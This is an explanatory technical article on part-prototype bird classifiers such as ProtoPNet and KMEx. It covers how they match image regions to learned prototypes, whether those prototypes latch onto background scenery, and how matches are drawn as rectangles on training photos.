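# Part prototypes in bird image classifiers and whether they rely on the background

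## What is a part prototype, and how does it help to name a bird?

A part prototype is a list of numbers, stored inside an image classifier, that represents one region of one training photo, such as the yellow stripe on the wing of a golden-winged warbler. To classify a new photo, the classifier compares the photo's regions with its prototypes and picks the class whose prototypes match best. These classifiers are called part-prototype models. They belong to interpretable machine learning, the study of models whose workings people can follow, and they explain an answer by pairing a region of the new photo with the training-photo region it resembles.

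The design goes back to ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tested on bird photographs in *This Looks Like That*. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models, 42 of them about images. They found that the early models tend to learn prototypes of the background, which they attribute to biases in the datasets. In bird photos the background is water, branches or sky, so the classifier may have learned the scenery along with the bird.

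### Two hundred species of bird

Birds are a hard test because the differences between species can be tiny while the differences within a species are large. Wah, Branson and colleagues note in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that many sparrows look nearly the same even to expert bird watchers. Yet two photos of one species may differ in lighting, background and pose. The bird may be flying in one and half hidden behind a branch in the other. Researchers call this kind of task fine-grained classification. A program has to pick up small details to succeed at it, so a method that works with parts seems a natural fit.

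Bird species also keep to particular habitats. Albatrosses are found over open sea and woodpeckers on tree trunks, so the background helps to identify the species. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, a 2023 paper that proposes a variant of ProtoPNet, treats it as well known that prototypes also pick up oceans, tree branches and human hands when these help to tell classes apart.

The standard photo collection is Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB, which has two editions. Both cover 200 species, most of them North American, with photos taken from Flickr and filtered by paid online workers. The 2010 edition has 6,033 photos, which TensorFlow's dataset catalogue splits into 3,000 for training and 3,033 for testing. Each photo comes with a box around the bird, a rough outline of its shape and a set of attributes, according to the original technical report, *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*. The 2011 edition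 has 11,788 photos, which TensorFlow splits into 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. That gives about 30 training photos per species, compared with 15 in the 2010 edition.

ProtoPNet and its best-known successors use the 2011 edition of CUB, which is usually the one meant when no year is given. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) instead cites the 2010 edition and reports 6,000 images. That edition has half as many training photos and a different test set, so the paper's accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the others.

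The 2011 photos also carry an unusual amount of human annotation. Besides the box and an object mask that separates bird from background, Wah and colleagues supply 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as particular belly colours, and the positions of 15 body parts:

- on the head and neck, the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes;
- on the rest of the bird, the back, belly, breast, tail, both wings and both legs.

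Five workers clicked on each part in each photo, and the recorded position is the median of their clicks. All 15 points lie on the bird, so a measure built on them can show which body part a prototype matches. The points don't label background such as water or bark, so a researcher needs the mask to detect matches there.

Caltech warns that some of CUB's photos also appear in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photos used to pretrain most backbones. A backbone may therefore have been trained on some of the CUB test photos before the experiment began.

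### One photo through ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues use a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker as one of their examples. They crop their photos to the box around the bird and resize them to 224 by 224 pixels. The photo then goes through the backbone, a convolutional network such as ResNet34 that has been pretrained on ImageNet, with two small layers added on top. The output is the feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds one feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. If the photo were divided evenly among the cells, each would cover a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but pixels well outside that square can also influence the cell.

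A prototype is a vector of the same length as a cell's vector, so the two can be compared number by number. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. For every prototype it computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells: the differences between the two vectors, squared and added up. It then converts each distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

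Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Without ε, the expression is log(1 + 1/d²), which approaches zero for distant cells and rises steeply for close ones. A near cell with d² = 0.02 scores log 51, or about 3.93, while a far cell with d² = 2 scores log(3/2), or about 0.41. If the two vectors are identical, the score reaches its maximum of log(1/ε), which is about 13.8 when ε is one millionth, the value used in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*.

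Real scores fall in the same range. In an example with a clay-colored sparrow, Chen and colleagues give a score of 3.954 for the prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for the prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a very similar bird. By the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

The 49 scores for one prototype form its similarity map. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest score from this map and discards its position, so a match in the corner of the image counts as much as a match in the middle. It also computes the score in the same way whether a cell shows bark or feathers.

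What remains is a weighted sum. Each prototype's best score, multiplied by a learned weight, adds points to a species' total. For the woodpecker photo, Chen and colleagues print three of the matches for the correct species and three for a rival, the red-cockaded woodpecker:

| Species | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
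| | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| | | **Total, all matches** | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| | | **Total, all matches** | **16.886** |

The best match for the red-bellied woodpecker is on the head and the next best is on the wing, as one would expect from a field guide. Finally, a function called softmax exponentiates the totals to turn them into probabilities. A lead of 15.85 points makes the red-bellied woodpecker more than seven million times as probable as its rival.

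The three matches shown in the figure account for only 16.9 of the winning class's 32.7 points. The rest come from matches that the figure leaves out, so an explanation that shows only the top few prototypes can look sensible even when much of the score comes from elsewhere in the photo.

### How training produces the prototypes

The prototypes are learned rather than selected by hand. They start as arbitrary vectors, and training shapes them in three stages, which Chen and colleagues may repeat.

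The opening stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of changing a network in many small steps that each lower a loss. The weights of the final layer stay fixed meanwhile. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, so a match with a foreign prototype counts against the right answer. The loss to be lowered is

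cross-entropy + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the terms. Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss and is high when the model gives the correct species a low probability. The other two terms concern distances:

- cluster cost = the average, over all training photos, of the smallest d² between any cell of the photo and any prototype of the photo's own species;
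- separation cost = minus the average, over all training photos, of the smallest d² between any cell of the photo and any prototype of another species.

Suppose the sparrow photo's closest match among its own species' prototypes has d² = 0.02, and its closest match among other species' prototypes is the Brewer's sparrow head, with d² = 0.31. The photo then adds 0.02 to the sum used for the cluster cost and −0.31 to the sum used for the separation cost. Training lowers both costs, which pulls the clay-colored prototype closer and pushes the Brewer's prototype farther away.

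Each cost depends only on its closest pair of photo cell and prototype. A photo has 49 cells and its species has ten prototypes, so the cluster cost uses only the closest of 490 pairs. One prototype that reliably matches the bird's head can keep this cost low for a whole species. The other nine can then match anything that helps the classification without raising the cluster cost.

After this stage, a prototype is a point in the space of feature vectors and may not correspond to anything in a real photo. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from the training photos of the same species. The prototype is then the backbone's encoding of one cell in one training photo, so a program can display it as a region of that photo.

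Such a replacement could change the classifier's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the top species has a large enough lead. Their theorem assumes simplified weights in the final layer. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is between 14 and 16 points, about as much as the woodpecker had over its rival. The guarantee therefore covers confident answers, but it does not ensure that the nearest cell shows part of a bird.

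The last stage of training freezes the backbone and the prototypes and adjusts only the weights of the final layer. An added penalty pushes the weights that connect each prototype to species other than its own towards zero. Chen and colleagues want the model to identify a bird by what it finds in the photo, and to rely less on reasoning that the bird must be one species because it lacks the marks of another.

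### Why a prototype can settle on the background

No term in this loss rewards a prototype for staying on the bird. The training labels give the species in each photo but not where the bird is. Cross-entropy falls whenever a match helps to separate the species, whether the match is on plumage or on water. The cluster cost falls whenever the photos of a species share a similar cell, which for an albatross can show the sea just as well as the bill.

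The separation cost partly protects against prototypes that match the background. If a warbler prototype matches plain blue sky, the cost rises because photos of many other species contain similar cells. Chen and colleagues make this argument about any feature that a species shares with others. The cost works against scenery that appears everywhere, but it is much weaker against scenery that appears with only one or a few species, because few photos of other species contain a matching cell. This is the kind of background that helps to name the bird.

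Cropping images to boxes drawn by human annotators gives ProtoPNet, in its usual form, some information about where the bird is, even though the loss does not use it. But the crops still contain background, such as sky in the corners around spread wings or the branch under a perched bird. Chen and colleagues found background prototypes in their model and describe a way to prune some of them. *Diverse by Design* (2026), a paper on making prototypes less redundant, shows a ProtoPNet example with five prototypes on the background.

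### ProtoTree, ProtoPool and PIP-Net

Several later models keep the idea of matching parts and change what happens around it.

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, which places the prototypes at the forks of a decision tree. At each fork, a photo follows one branch if it matches the prototype and the other if it doesn't. All species share the tree, which uses about 200 prototypes for CUB and about eight decisions per photo. Projection happens once, after training, and searches the photos of every species.

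ProtoPool has a common pool of 202 prototypes for CUB, and training determines which of them each species uses, up to ten. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, also changed the score to the highest similarity in the photo minus the average similarity. A prototype that matches a whole expanse of sky therefore scores low, but one that matches a twig filling a single cell can still score high.

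*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, introduced a model of the same name that has no stored vectors. Each prototype is instead one output channel of the backbone, which learns early in training to activate the same channel for two altered copies of the same patch. The model then adds up the evidence for each species using a short list of non-negative weights, and it can abstain when it finds no relevant prototype. Every cell, including those in the background, has to divide its activation among the channels, and the paper mentions sky as a prototype likely to occur often.

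### Shortcut learning

The worry that prototypes rely on the background is part of a more general worry about shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as in the real world. The paper demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance collapsed when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

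A test set cannot reveal such a shortcut if its pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. The coincidence that makes the shortcut work is present in both sets, so a classifier that uses it scores as well as one that does not. Only pictures without that coincidence can show the difference. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach.

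The equivalent among birds might be the black-footed albatross, one of the species in CUB. Suppose nearly all its photos show open water, and a classifier learns to treat open water as strong evidence for the species. The CUB test photos come from Flickr, like the training photos, so the rule would also work on them. It would fail on an albatross sitting on its nest in the sand, and it might give the albatross's name to another large bird photographed at sea. The water is a confounder because it occurs with the species in the data but isn't part of what makes the bird an albatross.

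Whether such a rule is a fault depends on the purpose of the classifier. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and bird watchers often use habitat as evidence. The sea may be a good clue in a phone app for naming birds where they live, but it doesn't help in a rescue centre, where the albatross arrives in a box.

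## What does it cost in accuracy to let patches decide?

ProtoPNet uses only the best match for each prototype, so most of the 49 cells in a photo may contribute nothing to the answer. A patch vote uses every cell. The classifier assigns each one a species separately, and the photo gets the most common species. In a small test on bird photos, this rule lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Models that combine the cells in other ways lose much less accuracy, and some score higher than the ordinary network they are built on.

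### The KMEx experiment

The test comes from *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, in which Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues introduce KMEx (K-Means Explainer). KMEx converts a trained image classifier into one that uses prototypes. It leaves the backbone unchanged and replaces only the final layer, which turns features into class scores.

An ordinary ResNet34 averages the 49 cell vectors of its feature map into one vector of 512 numbers, the photo's embedding. For each species, KMEx groups the embeddings of all the training photos with k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its embeddings and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. The final centres are the prototypes of that species. KMEx gives a new photo the label of the prototype nearest to its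 embedding, among the prototypes of all species.

With whole photos, the new final layer barely changes accuracy. Gautam and colleagues tried it on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to photos of faces, and on each one its average accuracy over five runs was within 0.3 points of the original ResNet34's. Full training on the face photos took about 66 minutes, compared with 5.8 hours for ProtoPNet. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) likewise report in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* that a k-means-based classifier can replace the final linear layer without reducing performance.

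An appendix to the KMEx paper describes the patch version, which stops one step earlier. Instead of averaging the 49 cells and clustering the results, it clusters the cell vectors themselves. Each cell of a new photo then gets the species of its nearest prototype, and the most common label wins. Both versions have ten prototypes per species, and neither involves any further training of the backbone. The results on CUB were:

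| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 78.6% |
| KMEx, whole photos | 78.4% |
| KMEx, patch vote | 70.0% |

Gautam and colleagues call these results preliminary and the patch version a naive extension of their method. They give one figure for each classifier, with no spread over repeated runs. They do not mention whether they cropped the photos or how they broke ties. Still, the drop is too large to be explained by which photos happened to be in the test set. Even with the 3,033 test photos of the smaller CUB edition, a score of 70% has a standard error of only about 0.8 points. The 0.2-point difference between the other two classifiers amounts to about six of those photos.

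The paper cites the 2010 edition of CUB, but its figure of 6,000 images would also fit the 5,994 training photos of the 2011 edition. Gautam's online repository for the paper, *KMEx*, does not resolve this, because CUB is not among the seven datasets it lists as supported. The uncertainty matters little for comparing the three classifiers.

The appendix also shows some of the patch prototypes as rectangles on training photos. Several are on the background, and the paper presents this as a sign that the model uses background cues. That inference needs separate examination.

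### How water can outvote a bird

An invented example shows how the background can affect the vote. Suppose a photographer takes two pictures of a western gull flying over the sea, one from nearby and one from farther away. The gull covers 24 of the 49 cells in the first picture and 12 in the second, and water fills the rest.

| Vote | Near: bird cells | Near: water cells | Far: bird cells | Far: water cells |
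|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western gull | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Herring gull | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Black-footed albatross | 0 | 13 | 0 | 19 |
| Pelagic cormorant | 0 | 12 | 0 | 18 |

In the near picture, the western gull wins with 18 votes because the water cells, though they outnumber the bird cells, split their votes between two seabirds. In the far picture, the albatross wins by 19 votes to 9. Three quarters of the bird cells still vote for the right species, so the classifier recognises gull feathers as well as before, and the answer changes only because the bird takes up less of the picture.

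The same votes from patches of water would be correct if the distant bird were a black-footed albatross. Background can therefore raise or lower the accuracy of a patch vote, so the 70.0% does not measure how well the birds' own parts identify them.

### Why the vote may lose accuracy

Gautam and colleagues say only that the drop is unsurprising because the task is more complex. They did not test specific causes, so the following explanation is inferred from how the method works.

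The most obvious cause, as the gull example shows, is that a background cell has as much influence as a cell on the bird's head. KMEx runs k-means within each species separately, so dozens of species can end up with a prototype of blue sky. ProtoPNet's separation cost discourages such duplicates, but KMEx has no equivalent. Every cell in a new photo must get its label from one of 2,000 prototypes, so tiny differences between near-identical skies may determine a sky cell's label. Plain brown feathers pose the same problem, because many species have them.

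A vote also ignores how strongly each cell favours a species, so a large number of weak preferences can beat a small number of strong ones. Suppose that each of the 12 bird cells in the far picture favours the western gull over the albatross by 5 points, while each of the 37 water cells favours the albatross by 1 point. The gull wins by 60 points to 37 if the points are added up, but the albatross wins the vote by 37 cells to 12.

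Then there is the way the backbone was trained. An ordinary ResNet34 applies its final weights w to the average of the cell vectors z₁ to z₄₉, and by simple algebra

w · (z₁ + … + z₄₉)/49 = (w · z₁ + … + w · z₄₉)/49

The score for a species is thus already an average of 49 cell scores. In this sense the original network also classifies by cells, without losing accuracy. But training only requires the average to favour the right species, not most of the individual cells. A backbone can therefore do well with a few highly informative cells and many that are useless on their own. KMEx uses those useless cells to predict a species after training has ended.

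Finally, the patch version has to summarise far more vectors with the same ten prototypes per species. The 2010 edition has 15 training photos per species, which give 15 vectors in the whole-photo version and 735 in the patch version. In the 2011 edition, the numbers are about 30 and 1,470. A prototype that averages dozens of cells may well blur the small markings that distinguish one sparrow from another.

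A researcher could use CUB's outlines of the birds to tell some of these causes apart. Leaving background cells out of the vote count would show how much of the accuracy loss they account for, and adding up distances instead of votes would show the effect of the margins.

### Averages and maximums

BagNet classifies a photo using evidence from small patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it by changing ResNet-50 so that each cell depends on only a small square of pixels. In an ordinary ResNet, much of the photo can influence a cell, so a cell over water may also carry information about the bird. In BagNet, it can do so only if part of the bird lies inside its square. A linear classifier gives each patch a score for every class, and the network averages these scores over the whole picture instead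 of counting votes. The arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the result.

Brendel and Bethge tested BagNet on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture's area, BagNet reached 87.6%, compared with the 90.1% they report for VGG-16, an ordinary network whose cells respond to much more of the picture. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, which made deep learning popular for image recognition in 2012. Small patches can therefore carry most of the information needed for ImageNet. This result may not transfer fully to birds, since many ImageNet classes, such as typewriters and flamingos, differ much more than two sparrows do.

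One of the additional BagNet tests replaced each patch score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. This removes all information about the strength of the evidence, yet at some thresholds top-five accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points, so lost margins may explain only part of the drop in KMEx. However, a BagNet patch can score 1 for several classes or for none, so a patch of water need not affect the decision, while KMEx assigns every cell's vote to exactly one species. The forced votes of uninformative cells are therefore a more likely cause, although a test on ImageNet can't confirm this for birds.

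Local evidence can come from outside the object. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet largely ignored some backgrounds, such as the forest around a deer. But it often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of something greenish, because anglers often hold up their catch in photos.

For birds, *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* provides a measure of what small patches cost. The paper's model, PixPNet, scores prototypes by their best match, as ProtoPNet does, but restricts how much of the photo each cell can see. On uncropped CUB photos, its accuracy with three backbones was:

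| Backbone | Narrower view | Accuracy | Wider view | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 9.7% of photo | 75.3% | 33.5% of photo | 78.1% |
| VGG16 | 15.7% | 76.4% | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 80.1% |

Narrowing the view lowers accuracy by about 3 points with each backbone. Even this drop probably overstates the effect of using small regions, because PixPNet narrows the view by taking features from an earlier layer, which also leaves fewer layers to process the image.

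Unlike a vote or an average, ProtoPNet's maximum counts each prototype only once, however many cells resemble it. In the gull example, adding more water would not raise the albatross's score, because weak evidence from a large area of background does not add up. But a single water cell that matches an albatross prototype very closely can add as many points as a match on the head.

Taking the maximum can itself lower accuracy. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) tested this on cropped CUB photos with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional backbone. When they replaced the usual average over the cells with a maximum and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 79.6%.

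They also tested something close to a vote. Their model, OPAL, gives each species five channels in the feature map, or 1,000 in all, and each channel serves as a prototype. At every cell the channels must share a total activation of 1, so a cell of water has as much to give out as a cell on the bird. Unlike in a strict vote, the cell can divide its share among several species. Carretero and colleagues added this rule to two versions of the model that average over the cells:

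- with an ordinary final layer, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.7%;
- with OPAL's own final step, which compares the result with a fixed target vector for each species, it fell from 85.0% to 84.0%.

The loss of 8.6 points in the first case is close to the loss in KMEx, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for the match to mean much. The second case is more informative because the loss nearly disappears. The accuracy lost by giving every cell equal weight therefore varies, and it can be small if the rest of the model suits the rule. Training the model with the rule in place does not guarantee a small loss, since both versions of OPAL were trained that way.

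### What ProtoPNet cost in 2019

Most later papers measure their progress against ProtoPNet. In the version of their paper published in 2019, Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary networks that they had trained on the same cropped and augmented photos. They also trained three ProtoPNets on full photos:

| Backbone | Ordinary network, cropped | ProtoPNet, cropped | ProtoPNet, full photos |
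|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | – |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| ResNet34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | – |
| ResNet152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | – |
| DenseNet121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| DenseNet161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 75.7% |

On cropped photos, the largest loss in accuracy is 3.5 points, with ResNet152. With the two VGG backbones, ProtoPNet is more accurate than the ordinary network. The accuracies are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.4 points, so most of the differences are larger than the variation between runs.

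ProtoPNet is less accurate on full photos than on cropped ones, by 5.3 points with VGG19, 5.8 with DenseNet121 and 4.4 with DenseNet161. The extra background may be part of the reason, but the bird is also smaller once the whole photo is shrunk to the network's input size, so fine markings are harder to see. Chen and colleagues give no full-photo scores for the corresponding ordinary networks, so their figures don't show how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes when the background is left in.

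Adding up the class scores of several ProtoPNets recovers much of the lost accuracy. Together, the three networks trained on full photos reach 80.8%, and three trained on cropped photos reach 84.8%. The explanation is longer, though, because each species then has three sets of prototypes.

All these scores may be slightly too high. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, by Carmichael and colleagues, reports that accuracy on the test photos influenced training in ProtoPNet's original code. Training should instead be guided by a separate set of validation photos, so that the test photos remain unseen until the end. The paper also reports finding no such set in the code of ProtoPNet's successors.

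### The gap in 2026

Two models from 2026, OPAL and Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), have no reported loss of accuracy compared with ordinary networks that use the same backbone. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMP, which keeps each species' prototypes at right angles to each other in the space of feature vectors so that they don't become copies of one another. The set of all such arrangements is called a Stiefel manifold. Both models take the maximum over the cells for each prototype, so we can't tell from their results how a majority vote would affect accuracy.

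Both papers use photos cropped to the bird, but AMP receives them at 448 by 448 pixels and OPAL at 224 by 224. The fair comparison is therefore within each row:

| Model | Backbone | Ordinary network | Prototype model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | VGG16 | 76.5% | 84.2% | +7.7 |
| AMP | ResNet34 | 80.0% | 85.5% | +5.5 |
| AMP | DenseNet161 | 84.5% | 87.8% | +3.3 |
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 80.8% | +8.2 |
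| OPAL | ResNet152 | 76.0% | 80.7% | +4.7 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% | +1.4 |

The size of these gains depends heavily on how well the ordinary network was trained. ResNet152 is the clearest example, because Chen and colleagues also used it on cropped photos at 224 by 224 pixels. Their ordinary ResNet152 scored 81.5%, while the one in the OPAL paper scored 76.0%. OPAL's 80.7% is 4.7 points above the weaker network but 0.8 points below the stronger one. Carretero and colleagues trained all their networks for 30 epochs with the same settings, which makes the comparison consistent but may not give each backbone its best accuracy.

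ProtoPNet's own effect on accuracy also varies. With ResNet34, Chen and colleagues reported a loss of 3.1 points, while Jia and colleagues reported a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the variation between their runs. The OPAL paper lists ProtoPNet at 79.2%, 5.0 points below an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. However, 79.2% is exactly the score that Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet with ResNet34, and the OPAL paper took some rivals' results from earlier publications. The 5.0-point gap may therefore reflect a difference between backbones as much as the effect of using prototypes.

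Networks designed for fine-grained classification with no requirement to be interpretable set a tougher standard. Jia and colleagues include several, and the most accurate is PMG, which trains on image pieces of increasing size. PMG scores 84.7% with VGG16, 85.8% with ResNet34 and 88.5% with DenseNet161. AMP scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 points lower, respectively, which is about as much as the paper's results vary between runs.

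## How does a prototype become a rectangle on a training photo?

After projection, each ProtoPNet prototype is a copy of one cell vector from a training photo. The vector is a list of numbers, so a program has to choose which pixels of the photo to display for it. It can do this in several ways, and the model's explanations depend on which one the program uses, however accurate the model is. For the same prototype, one method may mark a branch while another marks the bird.

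### From a cell to a square of pixels

The simplest method divides the photo evenly among the cells, so in a photo of 224 by 224 pixels each cell gets a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the photo. The cell in the second row and fifth column, for example, gets the pixels between 128 and 160 from the left edge and between 32 and 64 from the top.

To display a patch prototype, the KMEx paper finds the nearest training cell and marks it with a red rectangle. But a KMEx prototype is the average of many cell vectors, so the marked cell is only the closest example. If a prototype averages cells of pale sea and cells of white plumage, the rectangle can show only one of the two. ProtoPNet doesn't have this problem, because projection makes the prototype identical to the displayed cell.

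### ProtoPNet's top 5%

Chen and colleagues draw a rectangle based on the whole similarity map instead of marking a single square:

1. They compare the prototype with all 49 cells of its training photo.
2. They upsample the map of 49 scores to the size of the photo, using interpolation to fill in the values between the cells.
3. They find the 95th percentile of these values, which separates the top 5% from the rest.
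4. They draw the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel at or above that value.

They mark the matching region of a new photo in the same way. Upsampling turns 49 scores into 50,176 pixel values without adding information. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* warns that the resulting smooth heat map can mislead non-experts into thinking the model scored every pixel.

The top 5% always contains about 2,509 pixels, but the size of the rectangle varies widely. If one cell scores far above the other 48, which all score the same, bilinear interpolation produces a peak that fades out across the neighbouring cells. The rectangle is then about 56 pixels wide and has three times the area of the cell.

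Now suppose two cells share the highest score, one in row 2, column 2 and the other in row 6, column 6. The top 5% of pixels splits into two small areas far apart. The smallest rectangle around both is about 171 pixels wide and covers 58% of the photo, although most of the pixels inside it have low values.

The second cell in this example adds nothing to the classification, because ProtoPNet uses only the highest score for each prototype. ProtoTree's drawing method likewise keeps only the highest score, setting the others to zero before upsampling (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*). A second match elsewhere therefore cannot stretch the rectangle.

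### When the box and the map disagree

A rectangle can give a different impression from the similarity map behind it even when there is no second match far away. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) compared the two for ProtoPNet on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts. For one prototype, the box covered almost the whole bird and assigned importance to the eyes, while the similarity map assigned them none.

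A test of which display was closer to the model's behaviour compared two rankings of each bird's parts. One ranking used the importance the display gave each part, and the other used how much the score for the correct class fell when that part was missing. On a scale where 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement, the rankings scored 0.75 for boxes and 0.83 for similarity maps. These are the corrected figures from the paper's errata. An error in the original FunnyBirds code had produced a score of 0.24 for boxes.

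Boxes did better than maps on three of the four completeness tests, which check whether an explanation includes the parts the model needs. On one test, boxes scored 0.91 and maps 0.84. Opłatek and colleagues attribute this to the boxes marking too many parts as important. A large box is more likely to include the right part, but it shows less precisely which part that is.

The similarity map is a better guide than the rectangle to which cells matched, but both are drawn as if a cell represented the pixels directly beneath it.

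### What can influence a cell

Carmichael and colleagues challenge this assumption with an example. If ProtoPNet swapped the rows and columns of its feature map just before comparing the cells with the prototypes, it would give exactly the same answers, because it discards the position of the best match. But the rectangle for a match at the top right would now appear at the bottom left. A cell's position in the grid therefore isn't enough to show where its information came from.

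In an ordinary convolutional network, a cell's position carries some information, but the cell depends on far more of the image than its own square. Its theoretical receptive field contains every pixel that could affect it, and can be found by tracing the network's connections backwards. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three convolutions in a row, each combining a square of 3 by 3 positions. The receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels after the first convolution, 5 by 5 after the second and 7 by 7 after the third.

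The receptive field grows much faster in a network that also shrinks its grid. By the end of ResNet34, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so each 3 by 3 convolution widens the field by 64 pixels. The last five convolutions alone add 320 pixels, more than the width of the photo.

According to Carmichael and colleagues, the average receptive field covers the whole photo in most of the networks used for ProtoPNet and its successors. VGG networks have smaller fields, averaging about 70% of the photo for VGG19. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's own code calculates receptive fields but never uses the result.

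A cell over water can carry information about a bird. Suppose an albatross flies just to the left of a cell whose square contains only sea. The cell's vector may encode the edge of the wing, and a prototype copied from it may respond to wings even though its rectangle shows water. Likewise, a cell in the middle of the bird may encode the sea around it, so a prototype whose rectangle shows plumage may still respond to the background.

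But the pixels in the theoretical field don't all have the same influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that in many cases influence follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre of the field and fading quickly towards the edges. The effective receptive field, the part with a noticeable influence in practice, is only a fraction of the theoretical one.

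This gives some support for upsampling, since the centre of the field is usually near the cell's own square. However, a single photo can depart from the general bell-curve pattern. If the centre shows flat grey water and a bright beak lies farther out, the beak may affect the cell more than the water does.

Xu-Darme and colleagues estimated the effective field of prototypes by blacking out the most relevant pixels until little of the similarity score remained. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet50 backbone, the score fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the photo was blacked out. With VGG19 it took about 7%, even though VGG19 has the smaller theoretical field. The two backbones were also pretrained on different photos, so their design may not be the only reason for the difference. An area of 2% is about the size of one cell's square, but the blacked-out pixels can lie outside that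 square and need not be next to each other.

### Tracing a score back to its pixels

Finding those pixels requires a method that uses the trained network, not just the position of the cell. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) for this purpose. PRP divides up the similarity score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

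PRP first assigns the whole score to the best-matching cell and nothing to the other 48. It then divides the score among the numbers in that cell's vector, giving larger shares to those closer to the prototype's numbers. Each share is proportional to 1/d, where d is the squared difference between the cell's number and the prototype's number at the same position.

For example, if a vector has only three numbers, and their squared differences from the prototype are 0.001, 0.009 and 0.010, the total is 0.02 and the similarity score is about 3.93. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, the three numbers' shares of that score are about 83%, 9% and 8%, so the number closest to the prototype gets 3.25 of the 3.93 points.

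PRP then goes back through the backbone layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each one raised the unit's value. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and its inputs contributed 4, 2 and −1, the first two inputs receive 2 and 1, and the third receives nothing because it lowered the value. The last step, from the first layer to the pixels, uses a slightly different rule that takes into account the smallest and largest values a pixel can have.

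PRP can therefore highlight an area outside the cell's square. If a cell lies over water but its strongest inputs came from a wing, PRP assigns most of the relevance to the wing. It can also mark several separate areas for one cell, such as a beak and a foot.

Gautam and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photo of a horse on grass, with a photographer's watermark at the bottom. ProtoPNet's heat map highlighted the lower left corner, so the prototype could have matched the grass, the watermark or both. The PRP map assigned high relevance to parts of the watermark. The watermark appears in about 15–20% of the horse photos in that collection, so the model could use it as a shortcut.

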